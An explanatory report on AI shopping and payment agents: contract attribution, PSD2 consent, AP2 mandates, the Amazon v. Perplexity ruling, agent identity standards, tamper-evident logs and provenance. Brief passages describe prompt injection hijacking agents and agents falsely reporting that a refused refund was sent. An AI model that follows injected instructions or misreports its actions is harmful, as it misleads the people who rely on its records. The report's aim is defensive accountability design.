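Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which a party can prove in any manner, for example by showing that a security procedure worked. One example in the official comments is a computer programmed to order goods when it receives stock information within certain parameters. The 40-euro order fits that example well, but the example doesn't settle the attribution of the 400-euro order, which is outside the agent's parameters. The comments also treat an electronic agent as a tool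 whose user is responsible for the results, so a court would probably attribute the larger order to the shop too.

An employee who exceeded a private spending limit could similarly bind the shop if the seller reasonably believed she was allowed to place the order. The legal basis is different, because US agency law treats a computer program as its user's instrument rather than a legal agent.

Section 10, on errors, helps individuals more than it helps companies that use agents. If a customer types 10 instead of 1 while ordering from the shop's agent, and the agent gives her no chance to correct the error, she can cancel the order. She must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This rule protects only individuals who make an error when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so the shop can't use it for the 400-euro order.

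The same section covers checks the parties have agreed on. If the seller had promised that its software would query any order for more than five items, and it didn't, the shop could cancel, provided it had followed the procedure itself. Without such an agreement, the shop must rely on the general law of mistake, which usually requires showing that the seller had reason to know of the error or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An order for ten items is hardly unusual enough to show either.

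Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which also applies in New York, courts can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. The Act contains no test for when an action is attributable, so courts need other law to decide that.

### The UN model law and unexpected orders

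In 2024 the UN's commission on international trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only where a country enacts it. UNCITRAL avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in the text, but intended the definition of an automated system to include AI. It explains in its guide that an "action" will ordinarily be an output the system generates. Contract law therefore treats the output as something a party has done, while a labelling law would examine the same output as content.

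Article 7 attributes an action by any procedure the parties have agreed on. If there is none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this. Both orders would be the shop's. The company that sold the agent wouldn't become a party to the contract, but the shop might have a claim against it for supplying a faulty product.

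Countries can also adopt an optional Article 8 on unexpected actions. It would prevent the seller from relying on the 400-euro order if two conditions were both met: the shop could not reasonably have expected the order, and the seller knew, or should have known, that the shop didn't expect it. The shop would have trouble with both. Agents' mistakes become harder to call unforeseeable as people grow more familiar with them, and the seller received a plausible order with no sign of a limit.

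What the seller "knew" is even less clear if its side of the sale is automated too. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The majority considered what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, and didn't cancel the trades for mistake. This test works for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but developers' knowledge is a poor guide for an AI agent, which can do things they never considered.

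Businesses can reduce the uncertainty by contract, for instance by agreeing that orders above a certain amount need a person's confirmation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers model terms they can use, though the text of 28 May was still a working draft. Consumers in the EU have a simpler remedy for many mistaken online purchases because they can normally withdraw within 14 days, a right that businesses, including the shop, don't have.

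### Authorising a payment in the EU

The shop may owe the seller 400 euros without having authorised the payment. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with its payment provider, such as a bank. EU negotiators agreed on a replacement for these rules in November 2025, but it doesn't apply yet.

PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The payer must provide at least two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, her approval must also be specific to the amount and the payee. This requirement is hard to meet when an agent shops unattended, because the payer can't approve an exact price before the agent has found it.

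One exemption covers online payments of up to 30 euros, so the 40-euro order doesn't qualify for it. Others cover payments to recipients on a trusted list, payments that a provider's risk analysis rates as safe, and certain secure payment systems for companies. A seller can also charge a card under an instruction that the payer authenticated in advance.

The shop authorised the payment if its employee Dana Reyes approved it in the bank's app, which showed her the seller's name and "400 euros", even if she didn't read them. If the agent used a stored card without this approval step, the shop can dispute the payment. The bank then has to prove that the payment was properly authenticated, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. But PSD2 lets a bank and a business customer agree to drop this rule, so whether it applies depends on the shop's contract.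 A shop that gave its agent the banking password may also have breached its duty to keep the password safe.

| Rule | The 40-euro order | The 400-euro order |
|---|---|---|
| UETA | Binds the shop | Probably binds the shop, unless the law of mistake or an agreed check helps it |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | Binds the shop | Binds the shop, unless both conditions of Article 8 apply |
| PSD2 | Authorised if the shop consented in the agreed form | Unauthorised if the shop's consent didn't extend to it |

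Even if the bank refunds the 400 euros, the seller can still demand the price if the contract is valid.

### How AP2 records consent

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to replace these arguments about consent with signed evidence. Google launched it in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. The current version is 0.2.

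In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the central document is the mandate, a delegation credential for a purchase. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, which means that it sets limits for a future purchase, or closed, which means that it applies to one particular purchase. For the shop's 40-euro order, with nobody present at the time of purchase, the process in AP2's *Flow Examples* would go like this:

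1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One allows a payment of up to 200 euros to a named seller, and the other allows one replacement from that seller.
2. A "trusted surface", which must be ordinary software and not a language model, shows Reyes both mandates. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so only this agent can use them.
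3. Reyes leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the seller signs a checkout that lists the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. Both contain a hash of the seller's checkout, which would change if anyone altered the order. The payment mandate also names the seller, the amount and the card.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the signatures and the limits, then returns a payment token.
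6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the seller, which compares them with the basket and starts the payment. The seller's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order.
7. The processor signs a receipt for the payment, and the seller signs one for the order.

If Reyes is present at the time of purchase, she sees the final basket and approves the closed mandates herself.

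Two checks would stop the mistaken order. The credential provider must refuse 400 euros under a 200-euro limit, and the seller must refuse ten items under a mandate for one. The seller can also return an error that sends the decision back to Reyes. AP2 therefore turns the shop's private limits into limits that other companies must check. This could also help the shop under Article 8 of the UN model law, since a seller that accepted ten items despite a signed mandate for one could hardly claim to be unaware of the mistake.

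How much a mandate protects the principal depends on its limits. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the basic limit applies to a single payment, so an agent that may pay 200 euros once a month for a year could spend 2,400 euros unless the mandate also contains a budget. Confusion over units can also lead to errors. The field for the single-payment limit takes whole cents, so 200 euros is entered as 20000, yet a short example for that field gives 100.50. The budget field has an example of 1000.00 and no mention of cents. A developer who copied 20000 into it might allow the agent to spend 20,000 euros.

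An agent could also place ten separate orders for 40 euros, each within the limit. AP2 forbids it to reuse an open mandate until it has received a rejection of the earlier attempt, unless the mandate allows repeat payments. This rule is weak protection because the agent itself has to follow it, and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a possible attacker. The documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. It therefore suggests that ordinary software should guard the agent's signing key. Wallets, networks and processors are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping mandates.

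AP2 doesn't help with the shop's 85-euro refund, because both types of mandate are for purchases and a refund has no basket for anyone to approve.

### What each party sees and what a dispute can establish

The seller receives the checkout mandate, and the wallet, the processor and sometimes the card network receive the payment mandate. *AP2 Mandates*, from the related shopping protocol UCP, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. The network can see the amount, the payee and the card, but not the goods, which the hash doesn't reveal either. A network could try to identify the goods by hashing every likely order and looking for a match, so AP2 requires the seller's signature or an added random value to make guessing impractical.

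The bank that issued the card may also receive a signal that an agent took part. AP2 makes this signal optional.

If the shop and the seller later disagree, they can gather the mandates and receipts, recompute the hashes and check that everything refers to the same order. These checks can establish what limits the user approved, what the seller offered, which agent's key was used to accept the offer and whether the processor confirmed the payment. Someone has to keep the original files, because even a reformatted copy can produce a different hash. AP2 doesn't specify how long to keep them.

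The files can't show why the agent chose ten items, whether the goods arrived, or whether Reyes read the screen. The agent drafts the mandates, so it could write "ten" and she could approve it by mistake. The signed evidence would then count against the shop.

The strength of the evidence also depends on who signed for Reyes. In one version of AP2, she signs with a credential from an issuer the seller trusts, such as her bank. In the EU, that credential could one day come from a digital identity wallet. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that FIDO sees the wallet as part of the basis for trust in agents. In the other version, the company that provides the agent signs with its key. The mandate then proves only that this company vouched for her consent, which is a problem if the company's own product caused the dispute.

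AP2 also doesn't decide who bears the loss. It supplies evidence to the card networks and courts, which apply their own rules.

### How the rival schemes compare

The other main schemes address different parts of the problem. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an anonymous research page, describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol of October 2025 as a way for servers to use signed web requests to check that an agent is authentic. The same page describes the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced in September 2025, as connecting a chat service directly to a seller's checkout. Stripe's token for these purchases is limited to one seller, a maximum amount and a set period. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives registered agents card tokens in place of the card number.

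| Scheme | Identity of the agent | Consent of the buyer | Evidence after the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A key named in the buyer's mandate | Signed limits or a signed basket | Mandates and receipts from several parties |
| Visa | A signature on the agent's web requests | Not the main purpose | Proof of which agent sent a request |
| Mastercard | Registration with the card network | Permissions linked to the token | Card records that identify the token |
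| OpenAI and Stripe | The chat service that sends the order | The buyer's confirmation in the chat | Records of the chat service, the seller and Stripe |

A seller could need more than one of these schemes. Visa's signature can show that a request came from a known agent, but that agent can still order ten items instead of one. AP2's mandate would reveal that error, but AP2 leaves sellers to decide which agents they trust.

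Companies have mostly published figures on support for their payment schemes rather than on use. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms backed AP2 at its launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, cites estimates that agents could handle 3 to 5 trillion dollars in transactions worldwide by 2030. This forecast doesn't show how many purchases any of the four schemes handles today.

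In September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and Ant International announced a "Know-Your-Agent" framework for recognising trusted agents, under which each company keeps its own risk controls, according to The Straits Times's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has published for comment a draft framework that would let the parties to a card payment find out what the consumer had authorised. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). For most card purchases, they therefore still can't see the shop's 200-euro limit.

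### Whether a shopping agent must identify itself

A website can't apply special rules to agents unless it can recognise them. Amazon tried to use computer-crime law against an agent built into Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The agent can shop on Amazon for the user. Browsers send each website a user-agent string, a short text that describes the software. A string that revealed the agent would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to use one.

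Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against Perplexity while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the injunction on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, so the court had to decide who had accessed Amazon's. It concluded that the user had, with the assistant's help. Comet runs on the user's machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The court also noted that the Act applies to "whoever" gains access, meaning a person, and that the assistant is a tool.

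Amazon had argued that the assistant acts autonomously and that its actions belong to Perplexity, whose servers direct it. Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held a company liable for causing messages to appear on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges said the earlier decision had assumed access without discussing it. They were also reluctant to interpret a criminal statute as broadly as Amazon wanted, because prosecutors might then be able to charge ordinary users with helping Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* records that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's interpretation.

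The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to "access" on the facts before it, left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling therefore doesn't give agents a right to hide what they are, and Amazon could require its customers to use only agents that identify themselves. That term would be hard to enforce against an agent that looks like an ordinary browser, and Amazon would have to enforce it against its own customers.

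In August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The underlying lawsuit went back to the district court.

### Whether agents' actions should carry a label

Amazon is in effect demanding that agents label their actions. The EU's marking duty doesn't require this because it excludes web requests and browser actions. A law could go further and require such a label on every order or payment an agent makes.

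Fraud control is the best reason to label purchases made by agents. Suppose a bank blocks any purchase completed within two seconds, because people are almost never that fast. Among 10,000 purchases, legitimate agents make 1,000 and fraudsters' software makes 20, all within two seconds. The bank blocks these 1,020 purchases, of which only 2% are fraudulent. If 900 of the legitimate purchases carried a label the bank could verify, it could let them through and block only 120, of which one in six would be fraudulent. Fraudsters could easily copy a label that is just a user-agent string, which anyone can edit, but a cryptographic signature is much harder to copy. Even with signatures, a missing label wouldn't prove that a person made the purchase.

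Merchants also claim a right to know whom they are dealing with, because an agent may ignore advertisements, misread a product page or send far more requests than a person. The usual answer is that a shop needs to know only that a customer will pay, not how she reached her decision. Merchants can reply that agents change their risk, because an agent's mistaken order is more likely to end in a return or a payment dispute. This supports telling them about the agent, but a signed statement of what the customer authorised would reduce the risk more directly.

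The main danger is that merchants would use the label to turn agents away. Amazon wanted to block Perplexity's assistant and has launched shopping agents of its own. If every agent had to identify itself, a large platform could admit its own and exclude the rest, and customers would lose the benefit of an agent that compares prices elsewhere. Amazon argues that outside agents can create security risks and make poor purchases that customers blame on the store. The Ninth Circuit found the evidence for both harms weak in that case, but another agent could well be dangerous. A labelling law could let merchants refuse an agent for a specific reason, such as a security fault, but not merely for carrying the label. Regulators would then have to judge whether the stated reason was genuine.

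Labels could also reveal more than the customer wants. A seller that learned of the shop's 200-euro limit could raise its 40-euro price, and a list of permitted sellers would show it who its competitors were. AP2 reduces this problem by keeping the spending limit in the payment mandate and by letting the agent disclose only the limits relevant to the purchase. However, a seller that acts as its own payment processor or wallet, as AP2 allows, could still see the spending limit. A label showing only that an agent placed the order would reveal much less, but if it also contained a permanent identifier for the agent, companies could use it to track a customer across sellers.

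Notice fatigue is a serious objection only to visible labels. A customer who saw "AI agent" beside every refund, delivery update and bank entry would soon stop noticing it, even on the one payment she should question. A machine-readable label avoids this and would also make mistakes easier to trace. For example, it could help a shop find every order from an agent that had been confusing quantities of one and ten. The shop could do this from its own logs without telling anyone else, but the seller and the bank can't search those logs.

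The case for a label is therefore strongest when it is machine-readable, signed, shared only with the companies handling the transaction, and accompanied by proof of authority. For the 40-euro order, the seller would learn that an agent was buying one replacement with the shop's permission. The bank would learn that the payment was within the shop's limit, without seeing what the shop had bought.

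## Recording what an agent did and for whom

The shop's 85-euro refund carries no watermark, AI label or signed mandate. If the shop's accountant later asks who allowed it, she has to rely on whatever the shop and its vendor recorded at the time. A provenance record, meaning evidence of where something came from, who changed it and under whose authority, needs at least eight fields to answer her. Here they are for the refund, with invented values:

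| Field | Value for the refund |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | Shop Agent 3.2, running model-1, session 0519 |
| Principal | Example Mugs |
| Permission | Spend up to 200 euros, under version 7 of the shop's rules |
| Instruction | Dana Reyes: "Deal with complaints about broken goods" |
| Tool call | Refund 85.00 euros on order 5521 |
| Result | Payment service accepted, reference R-881 |
| Human approval | None, because the rules don't require it |
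| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:03:22 UTC |

The same fields can record the agent's other actions. For the code change, the tool call is the edit and the result is the commit identifier. For an email, the tool call contains the text. For the 40-euro order, the permission field can point to a signed payment mandate.

The tool call and the result need separate fields because a payment service can refuse a refund, and the agent may still tell the customer that the money is on its way. The instruction field should identify who gave the instruction. The agent reads a customer's message that says "refund me 150 euros", but the customer has no authority over the shop's money. If a person approved an action, the record should include what that person saw on the screen.

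### Identifying the agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Thousands of shops may use a product such as "Shop Agent 3.2", and two sessions of it can behave differently because their users gave different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. If one session began sending faulty refunds, the vendor could use its identifier to stop it and leave every other customer's agent running.

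In this proposal, an ID consists of an identifier and attributes. The identifier could have one part for the system and one for the session. The attributes could include the system's documentation, a list of past incidents and links to any agents that the agent started or that started it. Chan and colleagues illustrate the links with a scam in which one agent creates many others to telephone victims. If the telephone company stores the calling agent's ID with each call, investigators can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. But a scammer can run agents without IDs, so the telephone company would have to refuse callers that don't present one.

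An identifier is just text that anyone can copy. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, invent one and attribute it to a trusted issuer, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and the issuer's signature protects against invented IDs. Attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent is harder to stop, because the ID has to be tied to the particular message or request. Chan and colleagues warn that an ID shouldn't be the only evidence in an investigation, since a stolen one could lead to accusations against an innocent user.

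### Proving who delegated the task

Even a genuine ID doesn't show that the shop allowed the refund. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, would add that evidence by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. Websites already use these standards to let people log in with an existing account or give an app limited access to one. The proposal uses three signed tokens:

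- The **user's ID token** comes from the login provider and identifies the person.
- The **agent's ID token** describes the agent.
- The **delegation token** carries the user's own signature. It refers to the other two tokens, states what the agent may do and gives an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has revoked it.

Reyes would log in, register the agent with the login provider and sign a delegation token that allows refunds of up to 200 euros until the end of the month. The payment service would check the tokens before sending the money. The tokens would show that an AI agent had made the request, whom the agent was acting for and whether the refund was within its permission.

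The permission also has to match what Reyes intended. People prefer to write permissions in ordinary language, but South and colleagues consider this too imprecise to enforce on its own. They suggest having a language model translate the wording into structured rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. "Small refunds only" might become "no more than 200 euros per refund", and Reyes could notice that she had wanted a daily limit. Structured rules hold even if an attacker tricks the agent's model. They are also easy to number, so a log can record that version 7 applied.

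Two copies of the agent could check a daily limit at the same moment, find 200 euros unspent and each pay out 150, together exceeding the limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that avoids this by reserving the amount against the limit before issuing a single-use credential.

Agents can also pass tasks to other agents. Cryptography can stop a sub-agent from widening the permission it received, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a model may have chosen that permission in the first place. A sub-agent can't turn a 50-euro credential into a 500-euro one, but 50 euros may already be too much for the task. The survey also describes a system in which an agent shared by several parties keeps its access while at least one independent authorisation remains valid. Withdrawing one permission therefore doesn't necessarily stop the agent, so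 the log has to record which permission it used for each act.

### Signing web requests

HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, lets software sign chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth is a project to apply it to bots and agents at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a version in which the agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the key's address, the time and an expiry time. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.

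A valid signature proves that the sender holds a key published at that address, but not that the agent is honest or that anyone authorised the request. Delegation is deliberately outside the protocol's scope. A seller could use the signature to recognise an agent that has visited before, but not to find out about the shop's 200-euro limit.

The agent may also sign as little as the website's domain name, the signature's creation and expiry times, and details of the signing key. Anyone who sees such a request can reuse the signature for a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. If an agent requested a refund this way, an attacker who intercepted the request could change 85 euros to 850 without invalidating the signature. To prevent this, the agent must also sign a digest of the request's contents. The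 digest is optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, but an agent that moves money should always include it.

The refund is probably outside the scope of Web Bot Auth anyway. The IETF working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers websites meant mainly for people and excludes programmable interfaces and communication between agents. The shop's agent could sign its visit to a supplier's product page but would need another method for its call to the payment service. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable method from WIMSE, an IETF group that works on identities for software. It requires the agent to sign the request's type, its target, a digest of its contents and the agent's own identity token.

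Kasselman and colleagues would give each agent short-lived credentials and exactly one identifier. They also say the language model must never have access to the credentials, so that prompt injection can't make it reveal them. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, would have to do the signing.

### Work at the IETF, NIST and the EU

The IETF formed the Web Bot Auth group in October 2025, according to IETF's *WG Action* (2025). The group planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026, but Meunier and Major's text was still a working draft in August. By September, the WIMSE group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. The OAuth group's proposed new charter from May, IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* (2026), adds authorisation for agents that act for users across several organisations. Another draft,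 IETF's *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), lists a companion specification for recording a user's confirmation, which could supply the human-approval field. A company that builds on any of these drafts will probably have to revise its software.

In early February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a project by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to demonstrate how companies can apply identity standards to agents. On 17 February, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The project paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST then started a series of articles on agent identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher,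 2026) argued in August for giving agents a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covered design principles in October.

Digital wallets may give the EU a way to connect an agent to a legally identified company. In footnote 21 of its Guidelines, the European Commission suggests that EU Digital Identity Wallets and European Business Wallets could identify agents, though business wallets were still only a proposal at the time. A wallet can store electronic attestations such as "this agent may buy goods for Example Mugs", so the agent could give people verifiable proof of who it is and what it may do. China's authorities are exploring state-run registration of agents' digital identities.

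### Logging each step

Credentials show what an agent was allowed to do, but finding out what it did requires a log. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording the activity of software, has conventions for AI systems. It records each task as a trace, which consists of timed steps called spans. The refund could produce this trace:

```
invoke_agent Shop Agent          14:03:18 - 14:03:31
  chat model-1                   14:03:18 - 14:03:22
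  execute_tool issue_refund      14:03:22 - 14:03:24
  chat model-1                   14:03:24 - 14:03:29
  execute_tool send_email        14:03:29 - 14:03:31
```

The indented spans belong to the first span. The agent can also pass the trace's identifier to the payment service, which makes it easier to match the two companies' logs.

Engineers use such traces mainly to find faults, so the usual settings don't suit an accountant. The conventions make it optional to record the contents of prompts and tool calls, because these may include personal data. The log might show that the agent called the refund tool but not that it asked for 85 euros. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. If the shop kept one in a hundred, it would probably have no trace of this refund. To turn traces into a provenance record, the shop has to keep every trace that includes an action,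 record the contents of the tool calls, and add fields for the principal, the permission and any human approval.

### Making changes to the log detectable

An employee who can edit the log could hide a mistaken refund. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function *H* turns data of any length into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each event also depends on the code before it:

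*h*(*n*) = *H*(*h*(*n* − 1), event *n*)

With invented and much-shortened codes, the refund would look like this:

| *n* | Event | *h*(*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reyes sets the 200-euro limit | 7c1e |
| 2 | A customer reports a broken mug | 04b9 |
| 3 | The agent requests a refund of 85 euros | e52a |
| 4 | The payment service confirms the refund | 91d7 |
| 5 | The agent emails the customer | 3f60 |

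Suppose someone later changes 85 to 58 in event 3. When the accountant recalculates the chain, she no longer gets e52a for that event. The codes for events 4 and 5 also change, although nobody edited those events.

Someone who controls the whole log could make the change and then recalculate every code. The shop therefore needs to give the latest code to an outsider at regular intervals. If it sends 3f60 to the accountant at midnight, she can detect any later change to the first five events. An edit before midnight would leave no trace in the chain.

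A chain is slow to check when the log is long. To connect event 3 to the latest code in a log of a million events, the accountant would have to process nearly all of them. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The software hashes each event, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one code, the root, is left.

In a log of eight events, the shop can prove that event 3 is included by giving the accountant the event and three hashes: the hash of event 4, the combined hash of events 1 and 2, and the combined hash of events 5 to 8. She hashes event 3, combines the result with these three hashes in order, and checks that she gets the root she received earlier. She doesn't have to see any other customer's complaint. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of *N* events needs about log₂ *N* hashes. For a million events, that is about 20 hashes, or 640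 bytes with a common 32-byte hash.

### What Content Credentials can record

C2PA, the open standard for signed provenance data, stores records called Content Credentials with the content. Each contains a signed manifest that lists actions such as creating, opening or editing a file, and can name the software that performed them. The manifest can also record that a trained AI model generated all or part of the content, and list earlier files as ingredients. A hash ties the manifest to the file.

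For the mug picture with the kitchen background, the manifest could list the employee's photograph as an ingredient, the new background as an edit and the result as a combination of photography and AI output. This approach works for pictures, video, audio and PDFs because their file formats can hold a manifest.

Plain text has no place for such a record. Software can hide data in text as invisible characters, but other programs often remove them, and in source code they look like a known trick for hiding malicious instructions. Commits don't fit well either, because a commit can change many files at once and git already has its own identifiers and signatures. A payment is a message in a fixed format, and the accountant asks about its authority and outcome, which a list of editing actions doesn't cover.

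C2PA can still help connect an agent's files to its log. A manifest that names the agent's software doesn't identify the principal or the permission, but Chan and colleagues note that a C2PA claim can point to an agent's ID. They suggest tying IDs to an agent's output with the method C2PA uses to bind data to content. If the agent made a PDF invoice, the manifest could include the identifier for session 0519. The accountant could then look up that session in the shop's log and see who authorised the invoice.

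### What the law requires

The European Commission lets providers use provenance methods to meet the EU's marking duty. The duty doesn't require a full provenance chain, so it doesn't oblige the shop or its vendor to keep one for the refund.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain, and it doesn't require hash chains.

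An agent that handles refunds isn't normally high-risk, but the same agent probably would be if the shop used it to screen job applicants. Even then, the logging duty hasn't started, because in July 2026 the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Until then, the shop's best reason to keep a full record is that it may need one in a dispute with a customer, a seller or its bank.

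### Privacy objections and technical replies

A permanent agent identifier could work like a tracking cookie. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could record where they encounter an ID and learn a great deal about the user's preferences. Advertisers could then try to influence that user's agent. Governments could force a vendor to reveal who is behind an ID, and service providers could rank users and unfairly refuse some. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. The shop might reveal only which suppliers it is comparing, but a personal agent that used one identifier for a clinic, a lawyer and a job site would reveal far more.

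One reply is to have the agent use short-lived identifiers, a different one for each seller, while the vendor keeps a private list that connects them all to session 0519. Sellers couldn't match their records by identifier, but an investigator could with the vendor's help. Kasselman and colleagues want an agent's identifier to stay the same so that audit records remain consistent, and inside the log it still could. However, a hacker could steal the vendor's list, or a government could demand it. For signed web requests, Meunier and Major forbid keys tied to a particular person and advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers. If the vendor signed for all its customers with one key, a website would learn only which company's agent was visiting.

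Selective disclosure limits what each recipient learns. The issuer of a credential hashes each fact together with a random value and signs the list of hashes. The agent reveals only the facts that a seller needs, with their random values, and the seller checks them against the list. The shop's agent could prove that it may buy goods for a registered business without revealing the 200-euro limit. South and colleagues see this as an advantage over a central login provider, which could log every use. However, two sellers who received the same signed list could tell that they had dealt with the same agent, so the agent needs a fresh copy of the credential for each seller.

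*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a design in which an organisation called an anchor vets bots and gives each one a credential. A bot can prove to a website that it holds a credential from that anchor without revealing which credential it is. The website can limit how many requests each bot makes, but can't use the credentials to link a bot's visits, block it individually or audit its behaviour. The design is at an early stage and hasn't had much security analysis. It would suit an agent reading product pages, but not one sending refunds, which someone may later need to trace. Chan and colleagues similarly consider IDs most justified where agents make financial transactions or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

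The log is also a privacy risk, since it contains customers' complaints and employees' instructions. Removing an event from a hash chain breaks every later code, so the shop can store events outside the chain and put only a hash of each event, combined with a random value, into it. If the customer with the broken mug asks the shop to erase her email, it can delete the text and the random value but keep the hash. The accountant can still check the rest of the chain, though she can no longer read why the agent sent the refund.

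## Checking whether a record or a mark can be trusted

Suppose the customer with the broken mug complains that her 85 euros never arrived, and the shop replies with its record of the refund. A court, or the shop's accountant, then has to decide whether to believe the record. It makes sense to begin with the checks that software can do in a second:

1. Does the signature match? The accountant recomputes the record's digest and tests the signature with the signer's public key. A mismatch means that the file has changed, but mere reformatting can cause one, so she should ask for the original before she suspects fraud.
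2. Who controlled the key? A key is just a long number. She needs separate evidence that it belonged to the shop or its vendor, such as a certificate, and has to find out whether anyone had already reported it stolen.
3. Was the permission in force at the time? The refund relied on version 7 of the shop's rules. If the shop had withdrawn version 7 the day before, the refund was unauthorised, even with a valid signature. A signer can also set its own clock back, so she should look for outside evidence of the time, such as the code that the shop sends her every midnight.
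4. Is the log complete? She recalculates the hash chain between two midnight codes, which would reveal an event that someone deleted or altered afterwards.
5. Does the log agree with outside evidence? She compares it with the records of the bank, the payment service and the mail server.

Outside evidence can reveal omissions that the hash chain can't. Suppose the log lists 14 refunds for the day, totalling 910 euros, while the payment service lists 15, totalling 1,060. If the accountant looks up each log entry in the payment service's list, all 14 match. She finds the missing 150-euro refund only if she also looks up each of the payment service's entries in the log. The hash chain is intact because the software never recorded that refund.

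Outside records are more reliable because the shop can't edit them, but the accountant has to check exactly what each one confirms. The payment service's "accepted" means it took the instruction. Only the customer's bank can confirm that the money reached her. An agent's own account of its actions can be false, so software outside the agent should make the record.

A seller who receives an order from the shop's agent can check less than the accountant can, because the seller has to decide within seconds and can't see the shop's log. The seller can check the signature, the key and the permission, but little else.

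### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed exactly this data, but the data may still be false. For example, the refund record names "model-1", but the vendor's software filled in that field. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users can't check which model answered them, and that a routing service could secretly substitute another to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that customers of closed models can't verify the numerical precision, the hidden prompt or the amount of reasoning either. If the shop later searched its log for refunds by a faulty model, a false model name would lead it to the wrong refunds.

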